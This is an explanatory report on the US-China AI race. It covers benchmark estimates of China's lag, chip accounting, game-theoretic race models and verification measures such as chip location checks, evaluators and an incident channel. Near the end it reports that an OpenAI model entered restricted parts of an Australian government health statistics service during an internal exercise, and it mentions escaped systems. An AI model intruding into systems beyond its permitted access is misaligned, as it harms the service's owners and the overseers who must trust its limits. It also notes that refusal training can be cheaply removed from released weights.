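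CAISI (2026) estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. It applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

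The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short, separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a long attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 came closer to the frontier on the short tasks than on the long attack, though AISI considers long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

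| Test | Chinese model | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, 2023–2025 | Best available | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
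| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |

Estimates of the gap vary partly because analysts use different methods. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that an analyst can compare the Chinese model with the next more capable American model, the next less capable one, or a smooth line through all the American models. The first method makes the gap look too short, and the second makes it look too long.

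Percentages can make the same gap look tiny. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. He compared scores on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's newest model had 81.1 and Anthropic's best had 83.4. But a percentage gap shrinks when a test becomes too easy to separate the leading models. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 96% and 97% on three mathematics contests, which left GPT-5.5 almost no room to do better. But on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that developers can't train on directly, DeepSeek scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

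### Why the true distance may be larger

The gap between release dates leaves out the time each model spends inside the laboratory before release. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one released six months earlier. If the American company had used its model internally for three months before release and the Chinese company for one, the real lag was eight months. Chinese companies could also hold models back, which would shorten the real lag, but outsiders can't observe either delay.

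The lag also grows between Chinese releases. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third on one global index in July but ninth by mid-September, because American companies had released newer models. A Chinese official who looked only in July would have thought China was much closer to the frontier than one who looked in September.

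A developer's choice of tests also affects how close its model appears to the frontier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, included some that are not public, and found the largest gaps on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished programming test.

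Chinese models may also get some of their ability from imitating American ones, a practice known as distillation. The Korea Times reported that the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of this on 8 September 2026. Two House committees concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken this way (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). If so, Chinese developers could be six months behind while they can copy American models, but much further behind if they can't. When a company keeps its best model to itself, Chinese laboratories can neither imitate that model nor measure themselves against it.

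There are reasons to doubt some of this. CAISI is part of a government that wants to show that America leads. AISI says its own tests probably understate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The lag on its cyber tests has narrowed from the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025, but AISI warns that this doesn't show whether open models will repeat the large jump it saw in April 2026 from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on cyber attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

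In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls, the state of Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation. Some earlier forecasts of this kind have not held up.

### What Chinese companies and newspapers say

In public, Chinese sources tend to use the more flattering numbers. In April 2026 Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) relayed Stanford's estimate of a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, repeated the 3% figure and called it the lowest on record. DeepSeek and Z.ai made their own claims in documents that also advertised their models.

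None of these is good evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Companies want customers and investors, and a state newspaper has little reason to dwell on American strengths. Both newspapers were also repeating Western estimates, so Chinese and American readers may have seen the same percentages.

Behaviour may be a better guide. If the Chinese government thought it was a few months from losing a decisive race, it probably would not have held up the H200 chips that its own companies wanted. Officials may think the gap is small enough to close with Chinese chips, or they may not see themselves as being in that kind of race, and the delay is consistent with both.

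### Whether Beijing can count its own chips

To judge its distance from the United States, Beijing also has to know its own strength. This is hard because, by the estimates described earlier, about half of China's AI compute is smuggled or rented abroad. Beijing issues licences for legal imports and can ask Chinese chipmakers what they produce. It has no such records for servers bought through a chain of resellers, or for servers in Malaysia that belong to a foreign company.

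Beijing could order Chinese companies to report which chips they use, including chips beyond its reach. But the companies have reasons to be vague. A report listing banned chips could leak and bring American sanctions on a company and its suppliers. Companies may also want to please officials who favour domestic chips. DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips, according to The Straits Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*, but an analyst quoted in the article said that Chinese developers still train on the latest Nvidia chips. A company that gave Huawei too much credit would lead Beijing to overrate China's chip industry.

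The official total suddenly doubled in late 2025. If this means officials are still deciding what to count, they may know little more about the whole stock than outside analysts do. However, Chinese intelligence and finance officials may have better unpublished figures.

This only weakly resembles the no-information case in the race models, where nobody knows their own strength and the risk is lowest. In practice, American companies know their own chips and models well. Chinese laboratories also know what they have, even if the government doesn't, and it is the laboratories that decide how carefully to test a system.

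Extending the 2013 formula for private information gives a rough idea of what happens when a government misjudges its own strength. With two sides and an enmity of 0.5, each side's safety level is two-thirds of what it believes its capability to be. Suppose both have a capability of 0.45. If each knows its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If one overlooks a third of its strength and thinks it has 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.2. Its score, which is capability minus safety level, is then 0.25 against its rival's 0.15, so it wins, and the risk rises to 80%. Undercounting its own chips could therefore lead a laggard to cut safety more than it needs to.

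### When a laggard takes the gamble

In that formula, each side chooses its precautions once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models states that can wait and learn, and examines when a laggard would use a risky technology before understanding it.

In their model, each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. Deploying the most advanced version it can build causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and deploying a version one step simpler does so with a smaller probability, δ₁. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. After each period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

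Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e*, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states. These are the payoffs of the 2013 model with 1 subtracted from each, so *e* still measures enmity. Because *e* is always below 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Take a laggard at level 1 that faces a leader at level 2. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt by the laggard ends the race, whether in victory or disaster, and let *L* be the average loss it expects if it keeps waiting. By deploying, it escapes that loss with probability *p*, but it pays the full cost of a disaster with probability δ₀. Deploying is therefore worthwhile when

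*pL* > δ₀.

Suppose that an attempt has a 30% chance of victory and a 20% chance of disaster, so it ends the race half the time, and that enmity is 0.6. If the laggard thinks it has a 90% chance of losing by waiting, then *L* is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and *pL* is 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27. This is more than the 0.2 chance of disaster, so the laggard gambles. The table shows how other beliefs would change its choice.

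| What the laggard believes | *pL* | Disaster risk it sees in deploying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has an even chance of losing if it waits | 0.15 | 0.2 | Wait |
| It has a 90% chance of losing if it waits | 0.27 | 0.2 | Deploy |
| The same, but its technology would end the race only 25% of the time | 0.135 | 0.2 | Wait |
| The same 90% chance, but enmity is only 0.3 | 0.135 | 0.2 | Wait |
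| The leader has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and the two are otherwise evenly placed | 0.255 | 0.2 | Deploy |
| It has an even chance of losing, and its own system is safer than it really is | 0.15 | 0.1 | Deploy |

A laggard is thus dangerous when it expects to lose, badly wants to avoid losing, and has a gamble with some chance of working. A state that is hopelessly behind has no reason to gamble, and one that has nearly caught up can wait. A laggard may also deploy first because it thinks the leader is careless and wants to prevent it from causing a disaster (fifth row).

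Stafford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the whole race. If the laggard catches up, the risk falls when enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough, and rises otherwise. They prove that, under certain conditions, a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie when *ep* (*e* multiplied by *p*) is above a threshold. Below the threshold the tie is more dangerous, except when *ep* is no more than 2δ₁ and there is no risk in either case. The 2δ₁ limit comes from the same reasoning as before. Two states that are tied and waiting each expect to lose half the time, so *L* is *e*/2, and even the simpler version is worth deploying only if *pe*/2 is more than δ₁.

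This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' result that, when information is public, a near tie is always the most dangerous race. In their model, a level rival can win only by cutting precautions at once, whereas in the later model it can also wait until it knows more, or deploy a simpler version that it understands well.

Making the technology slightly safer can also backfire by encouraging both states to use it too early. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most advanced version if its disaster risk is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader does too.

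China's leaders could reach either kind of belief from the evidence they have. If they accept that their models are 3% behind, they are probably in the first row of the table and have reason to be patient. If they learned that American companies had much stronger unreleased models, they might move to the second or third row, depending on whether they thought Chinese systems were good enough to win anything decisive. Probably no Chinese or American system is good enough yet, so *p* is close to zero and the gamble isn't worth taking. That could change quickly if AI becomes much more capable.

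Unlike the published model, the table allows for mistakes about the gap. In the model, both states see both knowledge levels at the start of every period, so neither can misjudge the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 work by Stafford and co-authors for the idea that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so raise the risk. The table suggests that a laggard that overestimates its rival's lead may instead give up.

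Stafford and colleagues briefly consider a world in which great powers can no longer keep secrets from each other. They expect that openness would make two bitter rivals safer if it brought them level. But it could also give a weak laggard the means to gamble, or push a state with a temporary lead to use that lead before it disappeared. The openness they have in mind spreads the technology itself, whereas Beijing could learn exactly how far behind it was without getting any closer.

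### American belief that China is close

Many Americans, by contrast, think China is about to catch up, even though measurements consistently put it months behind. Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none of them had a clear answer.

The question matters because Amodei has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead. If the lead is eight months, American companies could in principle spend up to eight months on safety, and if it is four, only four. An official who doesn't believe the measurements can't use them to set that limit. Qian thinks many people are still affected by the shock of DeepSeek's success in early 2025 and suspect that China has some hidden advantage that benchmarks miss, which no benchmark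 can disprove. American analysts in 1960 similarly couldn't rule out missile sites they had not found.

Qian goes through the supposed advantages one by one:

- **Talent.** China trains many engineers, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace missing chips.
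- **Data.** Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, so laboratories in both countries start from much the same material.

These are reasonable answers to the claim that China will soon overtake the United States in building the best models. They are weaker against the worry that China might use slightly older models more widely or more effectively. Qian treats that worry separately and thinks people often confuse the two. Some of her figures describe the recent past, and a change in American immigration policy could alter the first figure.

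Several groups benefit from saying that China is close. Companies that oppose regulation can argue that it would give China the lead. Amodei uses the same threat to argue for tighter export controls and stronger measures against distillation, so that the United States has room to slow down. The House committees call for an American alternative to cheap Chinese models and for penalties on companies that copy American ones. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that the controls encourage Chinese competitors, and a narrow gap makes the controls look like a failure. The Bloomberg Intelligence analyst thought his 3% figure cast doubt on how long American supremacy could last. Chinese companies benefit too, since customers who think Chinese models are nearly as good have less reason to pay American prices.

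These groups want different policies, so their agreement that China is close doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. Some of them also have better evidence than the public. American companies know how good their unreleased models are, so they could judge their lead better than anyone in Washington or Beijing, but they have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

If both governments rely on the public scores, they may think the race is closer than it is. In Stafford and colleagues' model, that mistake could make China more patient, but in the 2013 model, a leader that wrongly believes it is level with its rival drops all its precautions. This matters because the leader is more likely to build the most capable system first.

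## Ways to give rivals better knowledge, and what each exposes

Public test scores may be leading both governments to think the AI race is closer than it is. Better checks could correct this, but a check usually reveals more than the one fact the rival needs, and the rival may use the rest to catch up or attack.

### Why arms control is rare

Two rivals could usually save money by agreeing to arm less, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) attribute this to the monitoring such an agreement needs. A state has to reveal enough about its weapons to show that it is keeping the deal, but not so much that its rival learns how to beat it. If no inspection can do both, the two sides keep arming. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Unrestricted inspections in Iraq,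 for instance, would also have helped the United States choose targets there.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors certifying how much compute a data centre holds could also learn about weak points in the hardware and the security systems that protect it. If a rival used that knowledge to steal a model, the inspection would have helped it catch up.

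But some checks reveal little beyond the fact they are meant to confirm. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to scrap its SS-20 missiles, which carried three warheads, but could keep the similar SS-25, which carried one. American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons outside the closed canister, without seeing the warhead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, and that nobody has a comparable way to detect whether an AI system will do harm. Counting chips is closer to counting missiles than judging a model is, because chips are physical objects.

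Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects arms control agreements. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on their work to argue that the more closely these uses are integrated, the more an inspection reveals. It concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that control of superintelligence could work even if the trade-off between verification and exposure is imperfect. This is plausible if governments believe in the danger, because a state that expects a race to end in catastrophe should accept more exposure than one that expects it only to be expensive.

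The table compares six measures.

| Measure | What it mainly reveals | Who learns it | Ways round it | What else it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite counts | Size and power supply of data centres | Anyone who buys the pictures | Small or disguised sites | Targets for an attack |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents chips | Providers, exporters, and officials who ask | Front companies, many small rentals | Customers' business plans |
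| Chip location checks | Where a chip is | Whoever runs the check | Tampering, keeping chips offline | Sites of the buyer's data centres |
| Declared training runs | Size and timing of a project | The authority that receives the declaration | Secret or divided runs | How fast a laboratory is moving |
| Outside evaluators | A model's abilities and the laboratory's precautions | Evaluators and readers of their reports | Withholding the strongest model | Methods to copy, weaknesses to attack |
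| Incident channel | That something went wrong | The other government | Silence | What an unreleased system can do |

### Counting and tracing chips

Satellite images let a country estimate a rival's chip capacity without its consent. About 100,000 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 140 megawatts, so a site of that size needs electrical and cooling equipment that is hard to hide. It also takes many months to build, so the images can give some of the early warning that American officials once got from photographs of Soviet launch sites. But they show only how many chips a building could power, not how many are inside or whether the users are in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen.

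Customer checks can show who the users are. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 gives exporters a strong reason to find out, though Chinese companies could stay below its threshold by renting small amounts of compute in many places. The rule also gives Beijing no information about American compute.

A location check times how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server, signing its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 500 km away. If smugglers had moved a chip from Johor to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, its reply to a server in Johor would take at least 26 milliseconds. Senator Cotton proposed in 2025 that exported chips carry such a check. Chinese officials already suspect Nvidia's chips of hidden security flaws and would probably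 object. The check can't detect remote access, since a chip in Malaysia passes no matter who is renting it.

Better counts of compute would probably show a wide gap, since public estimates put the United States several times ahead. The three views of knowledge largely agree about this case. In both race models, a leader that knows it is far ahead can keep most or all of its precautions, and people who worry about misperception would welcome evidence against an imagined Chinese lead. The main risk is how the laggard would respond. A Chinese government that saw the full gap might give up, but it might also gamble on a risky system if it thought it had some chance of winning.

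### Declared training runs and outside evaluators

A developer that declares a training run tells an authority how much computing it will use, and perhaps when. This could show a rival that a project is speeding up, which the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models need to know to restrain each other. The United States and the European Union have both required such reports, though neither designed its rule to inform a rival government. In 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report their largest runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations.

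A declaration is hard to trust without a good count of chips. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates of Chinese compute differ by three million H100 equivalents. The 100,000 chips that Nvidia says are enough for an advanced system are about 3% of that gap, so a secret project could easily fit within the uncertainty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to evade checks.

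Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, say that to be sure the United States has no AI that threatens it, a rival must believe that the systems it knows about are harmless and that there are no others. Evaluators can help establish that the known systems are harmless. Ruling out secret ones might require tracking large amounts of compute throughout the United States.

Evaluators inside a laboratory can learn how capable a model is and how carefully the staff test it, and they could report these separately. CAISI's published assessments concentrate on capability. A report confirming only that a laboratory had carried out its promised tests would reveal its safety practice but very little about its lead. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests, so the report's findings would apply only to the version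 the evaluators saw.

The warnings drawn from the race models are about revealing capability, not safety practices. In the models' equilibria, each side already correctly anticipates the other's precautions. In reality, a government might deploy a risky system early because it wrongly thinks its rival is careless, and proof of the rival's precautions would remove that motive. But proof could also tempt a laggard to overtake a leader that turns out to be more careful than it expected.

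### If a check shows that the rivals are nearly level

Tests of models put Chinese models only months behind, which differs from what chip counts suggest. A check that measures capability might one day show a near tie.

Armstrong and colleagues' model makes the bleakest prediction, that a leader known to be barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a known tie is less dangerous if luck plays a large part in who wins. People who worry about misperception would expect the check to end exaggerated fears of a rival far ahead, but they would expect less benefit when the rival really is close. A government could use an accurate report of a tie to justify a crash programme.

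In a close race, published capability scores are the riskiest product of monitoring because they show most precisely how capable each side is. Compute estimates from satellite images reveal capability less precisely, since rivals with equal compute could still have unequal models. Declared training runs fall in between because they help each side notice a sprint but also judge the other's strength.

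Checking whether a rival has stopped could make a near tie safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium, two states that are level in the race have a trust problem when a catastrophe would be between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Each would pause if it were confident enough that the other had. Extending the model's formulas, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before, gives the confidence each state needs.

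| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Confidence needed that the rival has paused |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |

Imperfect monitoring could therefore be enough if both states consider a catastrophe much worse than losing. These figures depend on the model's assumption that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that saw its rival's pause as a chance to win would have to fear catastrophe more to stay out of the race.

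For evenly matched rivals, the most useful check would confirm that each had kept to an agreed limit without showing how strong either was. Special hardware might eventually do this by enforcing limits on the chips themselves. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

### Showing good intentions

Even a rival that knew everything about American chips and models would not know what the United States would do with a decisive lead. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling". Rivals that expected trampling might start a war to prevent it. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily give any country such dominance, but a rival that feared it could still act on that fear.

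Promises are weak evidence of a government's intentions because an aggressive government would make them too. Suppose that dominating its rivals would be worth 10 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If sending a signal means losing 2 whatever the government does later, both kinds will send it, since the aggressive one expects to gain 10. A government that makes a public pledge loses something only if it breaks the pledge. But if the damage to its reputation amounts to 3, the aggressive government will still break the pledge.

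The penalty would have to exceed 10 to make the promise believable. One of Patell and Guest's ideas is to put in escrow assets that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word. They doubt that any deposit could match what an aggressive government might expect to gain from dominance. They also point out that governments change, and that so much power might change a government's aims.

A rival is easier to reassure when it is unsure. To see a reason for war, it has to believe that dominance is possible, that the United States is about to achieve it, and that the United States would use it to trample others. If it gives each of these an even chance, the chance of all three is 12.5%, and a rival that would go to war at 20% needs no further reassurance. If monitoring proved the first two beliefs correct, the chance would rise to 50%, and the United States would have to persuade the rival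 that hostile use was less than 20% likely. Revealing a large lead could therefore make war more likely unless the leader could also show its intentions. A near tie would ease this fear, but in the race models it leads to the fewest precautions.

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weak signals. The United States could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Other countries could read the text but would find it hard to confirm that every American model followed it. Regular diplomacy would also help, partly because repeated meetings provide new evidence of a government's aims and a chance to negotiate more demanding commitments.

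### The American–Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement or specific project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wrote that the two countries had since gone more than two years without official talks, although Trump and Xi had agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials discussed AI during trade consultations that September.

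The two leaders met in Washington later that month. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had already announced plans for an incident line (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The two governments then said they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the governments would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

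On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected America and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Sharing these methods could improve safety practice without revealing either side's best model. Two months earlier Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez's *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026)). In the race models, a government that believes this has a strong incentive to cut precautions if the race is close.

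Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. By Patell and Guest's standards, an unwritten promise is a weak signal, though repeating it at later meetings might strengthen it a little.

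The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its models entered restricted parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. For people who worry about misperception, the risk of such a mistake is the strongest argument for a channel. The channel would mostly carry reports of events, which reveal less about relative strength than test scores would, so the race models give little reason to oppose it.

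But a useful warning might have to explain what an escaped system could do, which a government may hesitate to tell a rival. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents count, or what should happen after an alert. Without a definition of a reportable incident, either side could stay silent and claim it had nothing to report. When the race is nearly tied, a government might be especially reluctant to report an accident that revealed a new ability, and especially quick to interpret an unexplained intrusion as an attack.

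Another weakness is that one side can suspend a channel, as China did with the two countries' military hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss better crisis communication, and the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.
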